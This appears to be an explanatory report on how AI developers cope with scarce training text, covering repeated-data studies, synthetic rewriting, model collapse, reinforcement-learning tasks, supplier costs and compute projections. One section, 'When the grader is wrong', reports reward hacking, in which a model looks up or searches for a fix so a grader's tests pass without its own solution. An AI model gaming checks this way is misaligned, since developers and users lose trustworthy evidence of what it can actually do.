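Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same sizes trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh one, in line with the 2023 formula.

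For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, including repetitions, the average repeated token was worth only half a fresh one by the fourth or fifth epoch, whereas the 2023 formula puts that point at about epoch 25. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, an outcome the 2023 formula cannot represent.

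They found that the harm depends mainly on one quantity:

z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

Repeating text adds about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte to the loss, compared with training on the same total amount of fresh text. Bits per byte is a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total. With four epochs, it has five unique tokens per parameter, z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01. With 16 epochs, z is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29.

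Larger models can seem to tolerate repetition badly when the amount of unique data doesn't grow with them. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 at every size. Overtrained models can also tolerate more repetition. At 300 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token kept at least half its value for about ten epochs.

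The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on computer code had become much worse than at its best, while one trained on books had not. Spacing the repetitions out also helps, since replaying each part of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole collection each time.

In practice, developers often repeat only part of their text. When half the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when the model saw the subset eight times. A developer can therefore show a model its best sources a few times with little increase in loss, but relying heavily on a small collection raises the loss more.

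### Larger models, stronger regularisation and ensembles

Chai and Xiong used none of the usual safeguards against overfitting, so the limits they found depend on their training method as well as the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how much a developer with unlimited computing power could get from a fixed collection of text (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025). They used 200 million tokens of web text for most of their experiments.

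With ordinary settings, more computing soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each. They fixed this with much stronger regularisation, which means methods that discourage memorising. They used weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss kept falling as models grew, up to 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text.

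They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models start from different random parameters, so they can learn different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the projected limit for a single model of any size.

The table gives the gains as the multiple of text that ordinary training would need to match each method.

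| Method | Best result from trained models | Projected limit with unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| An ensemble of such models | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is a projection. The researchers estimated the loss of an ensemble with infinitely many members, and then the loss if each member were also infinitely large. The figure of 3.75 comes from five actual models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

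Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that and the original text. This method, known as distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in a model an eighth of the size. Distilling a single 300-million-parameter model also produced a new model that outperformed it, which is surprising because the new model had no new human text to learn from.

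The distilled model takes little computing to run, but the ensemble has to be trained first. If each of the five large models trained for 16 epochs, as the researchers' rule for choosing settings suggests, together they used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. One compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, so the ensemble would have used about 11,000 times as much computing.

Frontier developers have far less spare compute than that. One compute-optimal pass over 100 trillion unique tokens would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Claude Mythos 5. Multiplying that by 11,000 gives about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Versions of these methods that use less compute may still help, but a fourfold saving in text that requires this much compute is not realistic for the next few generations of models.

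### Changing the text on each pass

Another way to discourage memorising is to make the same passage look different each time. Interest in this grew partly because of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one. The hidden tokens change on every pass. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued that diffusion models do better than ordinary models when text is scarce.

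*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the diffusion models' advantage came from weak regularisation in the ordinary models. It compared the two types at 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens of text. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay reduced the diffusion model's loss to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42.

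Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss slightly across models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even with strong weight decay. For collections of 200 million to 400 million tokens, they estimate that hiding tokens helped as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text.

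The largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so this gain is weaker evidence of improvement than the lower loss.

To make that estimate, Xu and colleagues needed a new formula for the loss:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

As in the Chinchilla formula, L is the loss, E is the floor, N is the number of parameters, and A, B and α are constants fitted to experiments. U is the number of unique tokens. The new constant ρ sets how sharply the loss changes from being limited by the model's size to being limited by its text. The formula omits the number of epochs because it describes the best result after tuning.

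The Chinchilla formula has two separate penalties, so it predicts that doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In these experiments, larger models gained more from extra text, and the new formula accounts for this. Xu and colleagues fitted it to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the results at 400 million. Its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for the 2023 formula.

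Chen and colleagues tried several other ways of varying the text with their 150-million-parameter model. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841. Reversing half the passages gave 3.910, and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead gave 3.870. The best combination used all three methods but replaced only 5% of the tokens. It reached 3.805 and kept improving until epoch 68.

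The methods can also interfere with each other. Combining 15% random replacement with prediction further ahead gave 3.995, hardly better than plain repetition. The random tokens probably removed context that the model needed to predict further ahead.

Part of Chen and colleagues' improvement may come from comparing against a weak baseline. They used a weight decay of 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size on a somewhat larger dataset. Stronger weight decay removed the apparent advantage of diffusion models, and it might also shrink Chen and colleagues' gains.

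Varying the text helps only when it is repeated many times. Chai and Xiong split the same words into different tokens on each pass. This raised the loss when they trained for four epochs or fewer, but removed about three quarters of the damage from repetition between epochs 4 and 16.

### Smaller batches take longer

Training software adjusts a model's parameters after processing each batch of text. Developers like large batches because the work can be spread over many chips. But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports that smaller batches may produce a better model when text repeats. Small batches make the adjustments noisier, which probably makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages.

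Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion unique tokens. Reducing the batch from 512 passages to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of useful epochs from 8 to 20. Min then rearranged the documents into new passages for each epoch and changed how the model stored and regularised its vocabulary. These changes lowered the loss to 2.946, and the model kept improving until epoch 32. Batches of 16 were too small and increased overfitting.

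Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model also had a billion unique tokens, and it performed best after about four epochs. The two experiments used different web text and training software, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the gap between 4 and 32 epochs suggests that the useful number depends heavily on the training method, and that no single figure from 2023 should be treated as a limit.

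Training for more useful epochs does not always make a model much better, and it takes time. Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens. The model would train for about 214 epochs over 22.6 years, using about 6,100 H100 chips. Min calls this extrapolation illustrative because it goes far beyond the experiments.

By the 6ND rule, that run would use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the estimate for Mythos 5. A frontier developer could afford the computing, but the run would take too long because it would need about 340 million adjustments, each depending on the one before. In Min's projection, extra chips would speed up each adjustment by a factor of only about four. To meet a deadline, a developer would have to use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model.

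### Repeated text compared with artificial data

A developer could also spend its spare computing on artificial data that isn't language at all. In pre-pretraining, a model first learns from material such as nested brackets or grids of cells that change by fixed rules, in the hope that it will then learn language from less text. (Text that models write or rewrite is a different kind of artificial data.)

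In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that training on artificial data before real text left models with a higher loss than spending the whole computing budget on the real text. This held for every kind of artificial data they tested, with the same budget and 100 million tokens of real text for each method. The budget of 10^18 FLOP was enough for only about two or three epochs, though, so they were comparing artificial data with repetition that is almost as good as fresh text.

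The warm-ups did help when Stern and colleagues used extra computing for them instead of taking it from training on the real text. Models trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text improved, but with a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared once the researchers had chosen the best starting parameters for each method.

They also reproduced an earlier result in which a warm-up improved perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. Rescaling some of the model's random starting parameters improved the version without a warm-up by 9.0%, which eliminated the warm-up's advantage. As with diffusion models, the method had looked better partly because researchers had compared it with a poorly tuned alternative.

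### Whether the gains would last at frontier scale

The main objection to all these results is that the experiments were very small. DeepSeek trained its V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main tests. Min's largest collection had 3 billion tokens. Even training each of the 8.7-billion-parameter models from 2023 took only about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for Mythos 5. The gain from artificial warm-ups vanished between 100 million and a billion tokens, so other gains may also disappear at larger scales.

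To test whether their gains would persist, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The projected saving stayed above fivefold each time, and the fitted curves for the different methods had nearly the same shape, which implies that the saving would be the same at any scale. But the tests cover only an eightfold range of text, and each point on the ensemble curve is itself a projection. Extending that curve another 20,000-fold, to the size of DeepSeek's dataset, is a large extrapolation.

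The second piece of evidence comes from a more practical task, giving an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

This is a large saving in text, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the model with more text used the original training settings and the ensemble used better ones. Better settings and repetition alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens might also have improved if the researchers had retuned it.

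The evidence is stronger for a few epochs than for these larger savings. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four epochs on tens of billions of tokens. Chai and Xiong found that the best number stayed near four as models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, provided the unique text grew with them. They also found that, at 20 tokens per parameter, repeating part of the text did a fifth to a third less harm at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million. Neither study reaches frontier scale, but neither suggests that mild repetition becomes more harmful as models and datasets grow together.

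## Data made by models and by paid experts

After a few passes over the same text, a model learns less from each additional one. A developer that wants more data can have a model write some, or it can pay experts to write problems for reinforcement learning. Model-written text is very cheap, but most of its facts come from text that developers already have. Expert-written problems can add something new, but they cost hundreds of dollars each and work best where a program can check the answer.

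### Rewriting the web

Most synthetic text for pretraining begins as a web page. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, describe the process in detail. They used it to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. A large model grades a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learns to imitate the grades.
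2. The classifier grades the whole collection, so the developer can separate the best pages from the worst.
3. A small language model receives each page with an instruction to turn it into, say, a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers, or a word problem with a worked solution.
4. The developer mixes the rewritten pages with ordinary ones and trains on both.

Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Models trained on pages graded 0 or 1 scored 8.8, and those trained on pages graded 4 or 5 scored 11.8. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten versions of the bad ones raised the score to 13.0, so rewriting can turn pages that a filter would discard into useful training data.

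The instruction given to the rewriting model mattered more than the model's size. Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, while turning them into word problems gave 15.3. A model with 27 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 1 billion.

Variety in the outputs also mattered more than how closely a model followed instructions. In a sample of word problems, Alibaba's Qwen 3 always supplied a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions. SmolLM2 still produced better training data. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the same word.

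Models write textbook-like material from keywords and outlines rather than finished pages. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took these from web text and asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write chapters with definitions, examples and exercises. The facts in such a chapter come from the model's own parameters, so its mistakes and gaps pass into the training data more easily.

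### How much rewritten text helps

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web pages alone, and textbook-like text alone was clearly worse.

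The speed-up is probably smaller for a frontier developer. The comparison used web pages from Common Crawl without quality filtering, and rewriting a page also cleans it up. Developers that already filter their text have less to gain from this cleanup.

Niklaus and colleagues used a harder baseline, a well-filtered web collection that scored 13.8 on their tests. The best FinePhrase mixture scored 17.2. Much of the gain came from reading comprehension and factual questions, but scores on everyday common sense fell. Rewritten pages full of questions and answers resemble the tests, which may account for some of the improvement.

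Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included the compute used to generate the rewritten text. They fitted a formula to small training runs and used it to predict that the best share of rewritten text for a run of 10^22 FLOP would be 32%. A 22-billion-parameter model trained at that share had a lower loss than models trained at 0%, 50% or 100%.

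| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What the researchers measured | Best share of rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on varied English text | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion | Scores on 12 tests | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues, ample web text | 22 billion | Loss on 16 kinds of text | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion tokens of web text | 3 billion | Loss on the same 16 kinds | 13–71%, rising with compute |

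For mathematics and code, Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text rose to 100%. The rewriting model, SmolLM2, had learned from better mathematics and code than the web collection contained, so its rewrites added knowledge that the original pages lacked. A developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to supply such knowledge.

The last row of the table comes closer to that developer's position. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text and used them to train a rewriter the same size as the final model. They then taught it to rewrite text using only 1,000 examples from a stronger model. At every model size up to 3 billion parameters, adding the rewrites beat the best result from repeating the web text. A model can therefore gain from rewritten text even when the rewriter was trained on little beyond the original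 text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured the gain in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. Their baseline was a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens with repetition and strong weight decay. Adding 32 rewrites of every page had the same effect as 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document raised this to 1.64, and inserting explanations between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80.

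These gains took 32 rewrites totaling about 3.7 billion tokens, nearly 19 for each real one, so a synthetic token was worth less than 3% of a fresh human token. The benefit from plain rewriting had nearly stopped growing by 32 rewrites. A Meta model trained on trillions of tokens generated the text, and its knowledge may have helped, although Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain.

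### Whether the benefit survives in large models

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less optimistic. They extended the Chinchilla formula to count each paraphrased or repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of paraphrased or repeated tokens, and η is the value of each D′ token relative to a fresh one. In the experiments, η fell as models grew and as fresh text became more plentiful. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing beat repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and lost to it above about 190 million. Extending the curve, the researchers project that paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters.

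Their largest model had 600 million parameters, so they extrapolated more than tenfold to reach the 7-billion figure. Roberts and colleagues dispute that figure because their 22-billion-parameter model averaged 0.983 bits per byte with rewrites and 1.061 without. But a third of that improvement came from computer code, which their web collection mostly lacked. On C4, a standard collection of web pages, the rewrites made almost no difference (0.828 with them and 0.827 without).

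Qin and colleagues tested their models on more text of the same kind as the training data, where rewriting has the least to add, so the two results are compatible. Rewriting can teach a model skills that the original text covers badly, but there is little evidence yet that it makes a large model much better at predicting ordinary writing. Even the 22-billion-parameter run was tiny by frontier standards, as were the experiments on repetition.

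Cost is not the obstacle. Roberts and colleagues estimate total compute as

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter and R is the share of rewritten tokens. The second term covers reading each page and writing the new version. In the 22-billion-parameter run, with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, it comes to less than 2% of the total. If the rewriter were as large as the new model and rewrote everything, it would take 40%.

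Generating the FinePhrase dataset took about 14,700 H100 hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $29,000, or roughly $60,000 per trillion tokens. Licensing a trillion tokens at Reddit's rate would cost $100 million a year.

### What developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models now routinely use synthetic text. The clearest case is Trinity Large, whose 20-trillion-token training mix includes more than 8 trillion tokens written by models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a dataset of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of it from Nvidia's Nemotron collections. Those collections contain ordinary web pages as well as rewritten ones, so synthetic text from them makes up less than 70% of the dataset.

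*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 10.6-trillion-token dataset that includes model-written code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives more detail about the data for its model, Soofi S. It lists every source in a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens, including synthetic sources, and how many times the developers repeated each one.

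A few generators and public datasets supply text to many models, so a systematic error in one of these sources could spread widely.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., Nature, 2024) is the best-known warning about synthetic data. The researchers trained a small, 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the cycle. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

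*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that developers don't throw away their old data. It compares replacing the data in each round with adding to it, using a simple linear model in which the error can be calculated exactly. If σ² is the error after fitting the model once to real data, the error after n rounds is:

Replacing: n × σ²

Adding: σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each round of model-made data replaces the last, every new dataset adds its full random error to the previous error, so the total grows without limit. If the new data is added to the old instead, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its random error shifts the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. These 1/n² terms sum to less than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other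 statistical models.

In this calculation, the error stays bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero. *Position* (2025) argues that developers who keep the original data can avoid collapse without holding its share above a fixed level. If they discard the real text, generating more synthetic text in each round only slows the growth of the error.

The calculation covers random errors, which partly cancel out. A language model also makes systematic errors, such as preferring common phrasings, which don't cancel out. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that these errors persist in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that even a small amount of synthetic data can cause collapse.

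However, *Strong Model Collapse* compares datasets of equal size, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer that has run out of text would instead add synthetic data to all the real text it has. Kang and colleagues also held the total amount of data fixed, and rewritten pages still improved their models. Their results with textbook-like text did fit the pessimistic prediction, especially with small amounts of data.

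"Collapse" therefore poorly describes what happens when developers rewrite human pages once and keep the originals. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, and newer web pages increasingly contain text from earlier models, so models could still slowly lose rare knowledge over several generations.

The most extreme use of synthetic text is to replace ordinary web pages entirely. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH, a dataset that its developers generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The model could answer questions without separate post-training, which a version trained on web pages could not. However, SYNTH scored lower than filtered web data in the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, 10.0 against 13.8. This approach looks like an efficient way to make a small, focused model, but there is no evidence that it would work for a frontier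 one.

### How a task produces training signal

In reinforcement learning, the data is a set of tasks, and the model writes the text itself by attempting them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at frontier developers and smaller AI companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, explain that each task has an instruction, a grader, and an environment that determines what the model can do. For a programming task, the environment might be a copy of a software project with a known bug. The model can read and edit the files, and the grader runs tests to check whether the bug is fixed.

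Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and 16 pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training software makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failed attempts less likely.

If all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, there is no difference to learn from. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that k attempts include at least one pass and one failure is:

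1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% pass rate on a task has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. With a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check answers quickly and easily. A mathematics problem often needs no environment, and software projects already come with tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that training o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, produced the largest gains in subjects where a program could verify the answers.

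### When the grader is wrong

A grader rewards whatever passes its check, even if the model didn't work out the solution itself. A model can look up the fix if the project's files include later versions of the software, or it can search for a published solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said resistance to it was the most important quality in a task. They also said models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year.

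Some failures involve no cheating. Programs that pass the same tests get the same score, even if some are much easier to maintain than others. Developers can have another model mark the work against a list of criteria, but that model can also be wrong. Many copies of business software are also full of faults, and a model trained on one may learn to deal with those faults instead of the real product.

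### What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Epoch AI concluded in *AI in 2030* that using more compute for reinforcement learning makes models more capable. Reasoning models have improved quickly since 2024, which is consistent with that conclusion. But this progress doesn't show how much each extra FLOP contributes, because developers improved their methods and tasks at the same time.

More compute lets a model learn from harder tasks. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the formula for mixed results gives a 6% chance of a useful result from 64 attempts and a 47% chance from 640, which take ten times as much computing. As the model improves, it also solves more of its existing tasks almost every time and stops learning from those. Developers therefore need a supply of new and harder tasks to make use of more compute, and Barber and Denain warn that without them much of it would be wasted.

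It is less clear how far the skills transfer. In an interview for *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, a product head at the data supplier Scale AI, said that reinforcement learning accounted for more than half of Scale's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. He also said that models transfer some of what they learn to new situations, but with "fundamental limitations". His admission of these limits is more credible because Scale sells this kind of data.

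### Who sells tasks and what they cost

Companies that began by supplying human-labelled examples, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now also sell environments. Specialist start-ups compete with them, and frontier developers increasingly build their own. Makers of business software can also help, since they know their products best.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which would cost several million dollars at $20,000 each. A developer can reuse a copy for later models.

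Developers all had access to roughly the same public web, but they can pay to keep a set of tasks from their rivals. These exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

Mercor's figures give the best indication of the market's size. The company had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to reporting by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its valuation a year earlier.

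About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists who do the work. They earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. In February the company was paying more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day. That is about $50 each per day, so most of them must work few hours. The revenue figures imply an average of about $2.3 million a day in the first half of the year.

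If an expert earns $100 an hour and the seller keeps a third of the price, a $200 task pays for a little over an hour of the expert's time and a $2,000 task for about 13 hours. Sellers have less trouble finding experts than managing them, checking their work and stopping them from having a chatbot write the tasks, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees.

Sharing a supplier carries risks for developers. 茄子 reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Mercor still plans to expand, opening an office in Asia next year to sell to customers including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

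Developers also want the records that companies produce as they work, which show how people handle real projects. Reliable prices are scarce. An advertisement from the data supplier micro1 in *Anthropic’s $437.4B Commitments, Enterprise AI Spend Hits $177B, Sequoia Closes London Office* (Dominguez, 2026) offers companies from $100,000 to more than $2 million for these records, but an advertised range is weak evidence of what companies receive.

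### Spending on data and spending on computing

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Its actual spending may have been much lower. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimated it at tens of millions of dollars a year in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* and expected the leading developers' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic's annual spending under $500 million.

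Computing costs far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI expects its research computing to cost $121 billion in 2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Investor.bg in *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*.

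| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers' payments to Mercor | About $560 million | First half of 2026 |
| Anthropic on environments, as discussed | Over $1 billion | Year from September 2025 |
| Anthropic on all computing | About $18.8 billion | First nine months of 2026 |
| OpenAI on research computing, projected | About $19 billion | 2026 |
| OpenAI on research computing, projected | $121 billion | 2028 |

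Nobody publishes total spending on expert data. If Mercor had a quarter of the market, which is a guess, developers would be spending about $7 billion a year at June's rate. That total, for all developers, would be about an eighth of what Anthropic currently spends on computing and OpenAI spends on research computing combined. Developers could therefore buy several times as much expert data without changing their budgets much.

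AI developers could not afford to replace web text with new writing by paid experts. If experts earn $100 an hour and write 500 words an hour, a trillion tokens would cost about $150 billion and take 750,000 people working full-time for a year. At that rate, the hyperscalers' entire capital spending for 2026 would pay for about 5 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek used for V4.

A dollar spent on tasks yields more training text than a dollar spent on human writing, because the model writes most of the text itself. A billion dollars buys 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or 5 million at $200. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task and 500,000 tokens per attempt. With those figures, 500,000 tasks would generate 16 trillion tokens in one training run, about as many as Llama 3.1 learned from. But this comparison overstates how much the model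 can learn from the tasks, because pretraining provides a correct answer for every token, while an attempt of half a million tokens may receive only a single score.

Mechanize also estimates that a developer spends $2,400 on computing for each task, assuming the task is used five times. This estimate may be high, since the company sells tasks and wants customers to buy expensive ones, and its assumed price of $15 per million tokens may be well above a developer's own cost. But even at a fifth of the estimate, computing would cost more than a $200 task. A developer that buys a cheaper task with a faulty grader can easily waste more on training than it saved on the task.

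Developers can easily afford large numbers of tasks that train models in particular kinds of work, but they cannot buy as much new human text as the web already provides. The scarcity of human text would still limit what a model learns about the world in pretraining, and the number of good tasks would limit how much it improves afterwards.

### Skills that both sources cover badly

Rewriting cannot supply facts that nobody has written down, or news that the rewriting model was never given. Training on rewritten text also weakens a model's everyday common sense unless developers mix in ordinary web pages. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this weakening to the loss of the web's linguistic variety.

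Graded tasks don't fill these gaps well, because they favour work that someone can check within minutes or hours. Sellers are moving from mathematics towards office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, where a correct result is still fairly easy to define. Whether software is well designed is harder to grade than whether it works, and a business decision may take months to prove right or wrong. Long conversations in which the user keeps changing the request are also difficult, and developers have only recently begun to ask for tasks that include them.

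Rane expects models from different companies to grow less alike as each developer chooses which activities to train for. One might become very good at accounting and another at booking concert tickets. If skills transfer as poorly as he suggests, a model could remain weak at any kind of work that nobody has bought training tasks for.

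## What slower money or scarce data would do to the trend

If spending slowed, the largest training runs would be smaller than the trend implies. Developers could still make runs that large if text were scarce, but each extra unit of compute would improve the model less. The formulas for training compute and loss allow a rough comparison of these effects.

### If spending slows

If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 125 times as large after three years. Starting from the rough estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, that gives about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2029.

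If spending on the largest runs instead grew 1.5-fold a year while price-performance kept improving 1.49-fold, training compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.5 × 1.49). The largest run would be only 11 times as large after three years, and would take six years to grow 125-fold.

| Case | Growth a year | Gain in three years | Time to grow 125-fold | When a dense, compute-optimal run needs 300 trillion tokens |
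|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 5-fold | 125 times | 3 years | Spring 2028 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 47 times | 3.8 years | Autumn 2028 |
| Runs grow only as fast as new chip capacity | 2.5-fold | 16 times | 5.3 years | Autumn 2029 |
| Spending on runs grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.2-fold | 11 times | 6 years | Spring 2030 |
| Spending on runs stops growing | 1.49-fold | 3.3 times | 12 years | Early 2034 |

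Growth of 1.5-fold a year would still be slightly faster than hyperscaler capex has grown on average since 2020. The trend would slow this much if developers' spending on the largest runs grew only as fast as the industry's capex.

Training runs could still get much larger after capex levels off, if developers were willing to give them a larger share of the world's chips. If capex stayed flat after 2027, as Wall Street forecasts, and chips kept improving, the world would have about 385 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. This estimate starts from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and ignores chips that wear out. A run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100-equivalents for three months, at 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. That is about 4% of the total, compared with the 1% to 2% that Mythos 5 probably used.

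### If the supply of text stops growing

The size and text penalties in the Chinchilla formula give a rough estimate of how much a fixed supply of text would limit performance. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 15 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens, the central estimate of the effective stock of text. To use ten times the compute without more text, it must make the model ten times as large.

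The table shows the penalties and the reduction in loss, calculated with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and with those Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for finite text | 0.036 | 0.011 |
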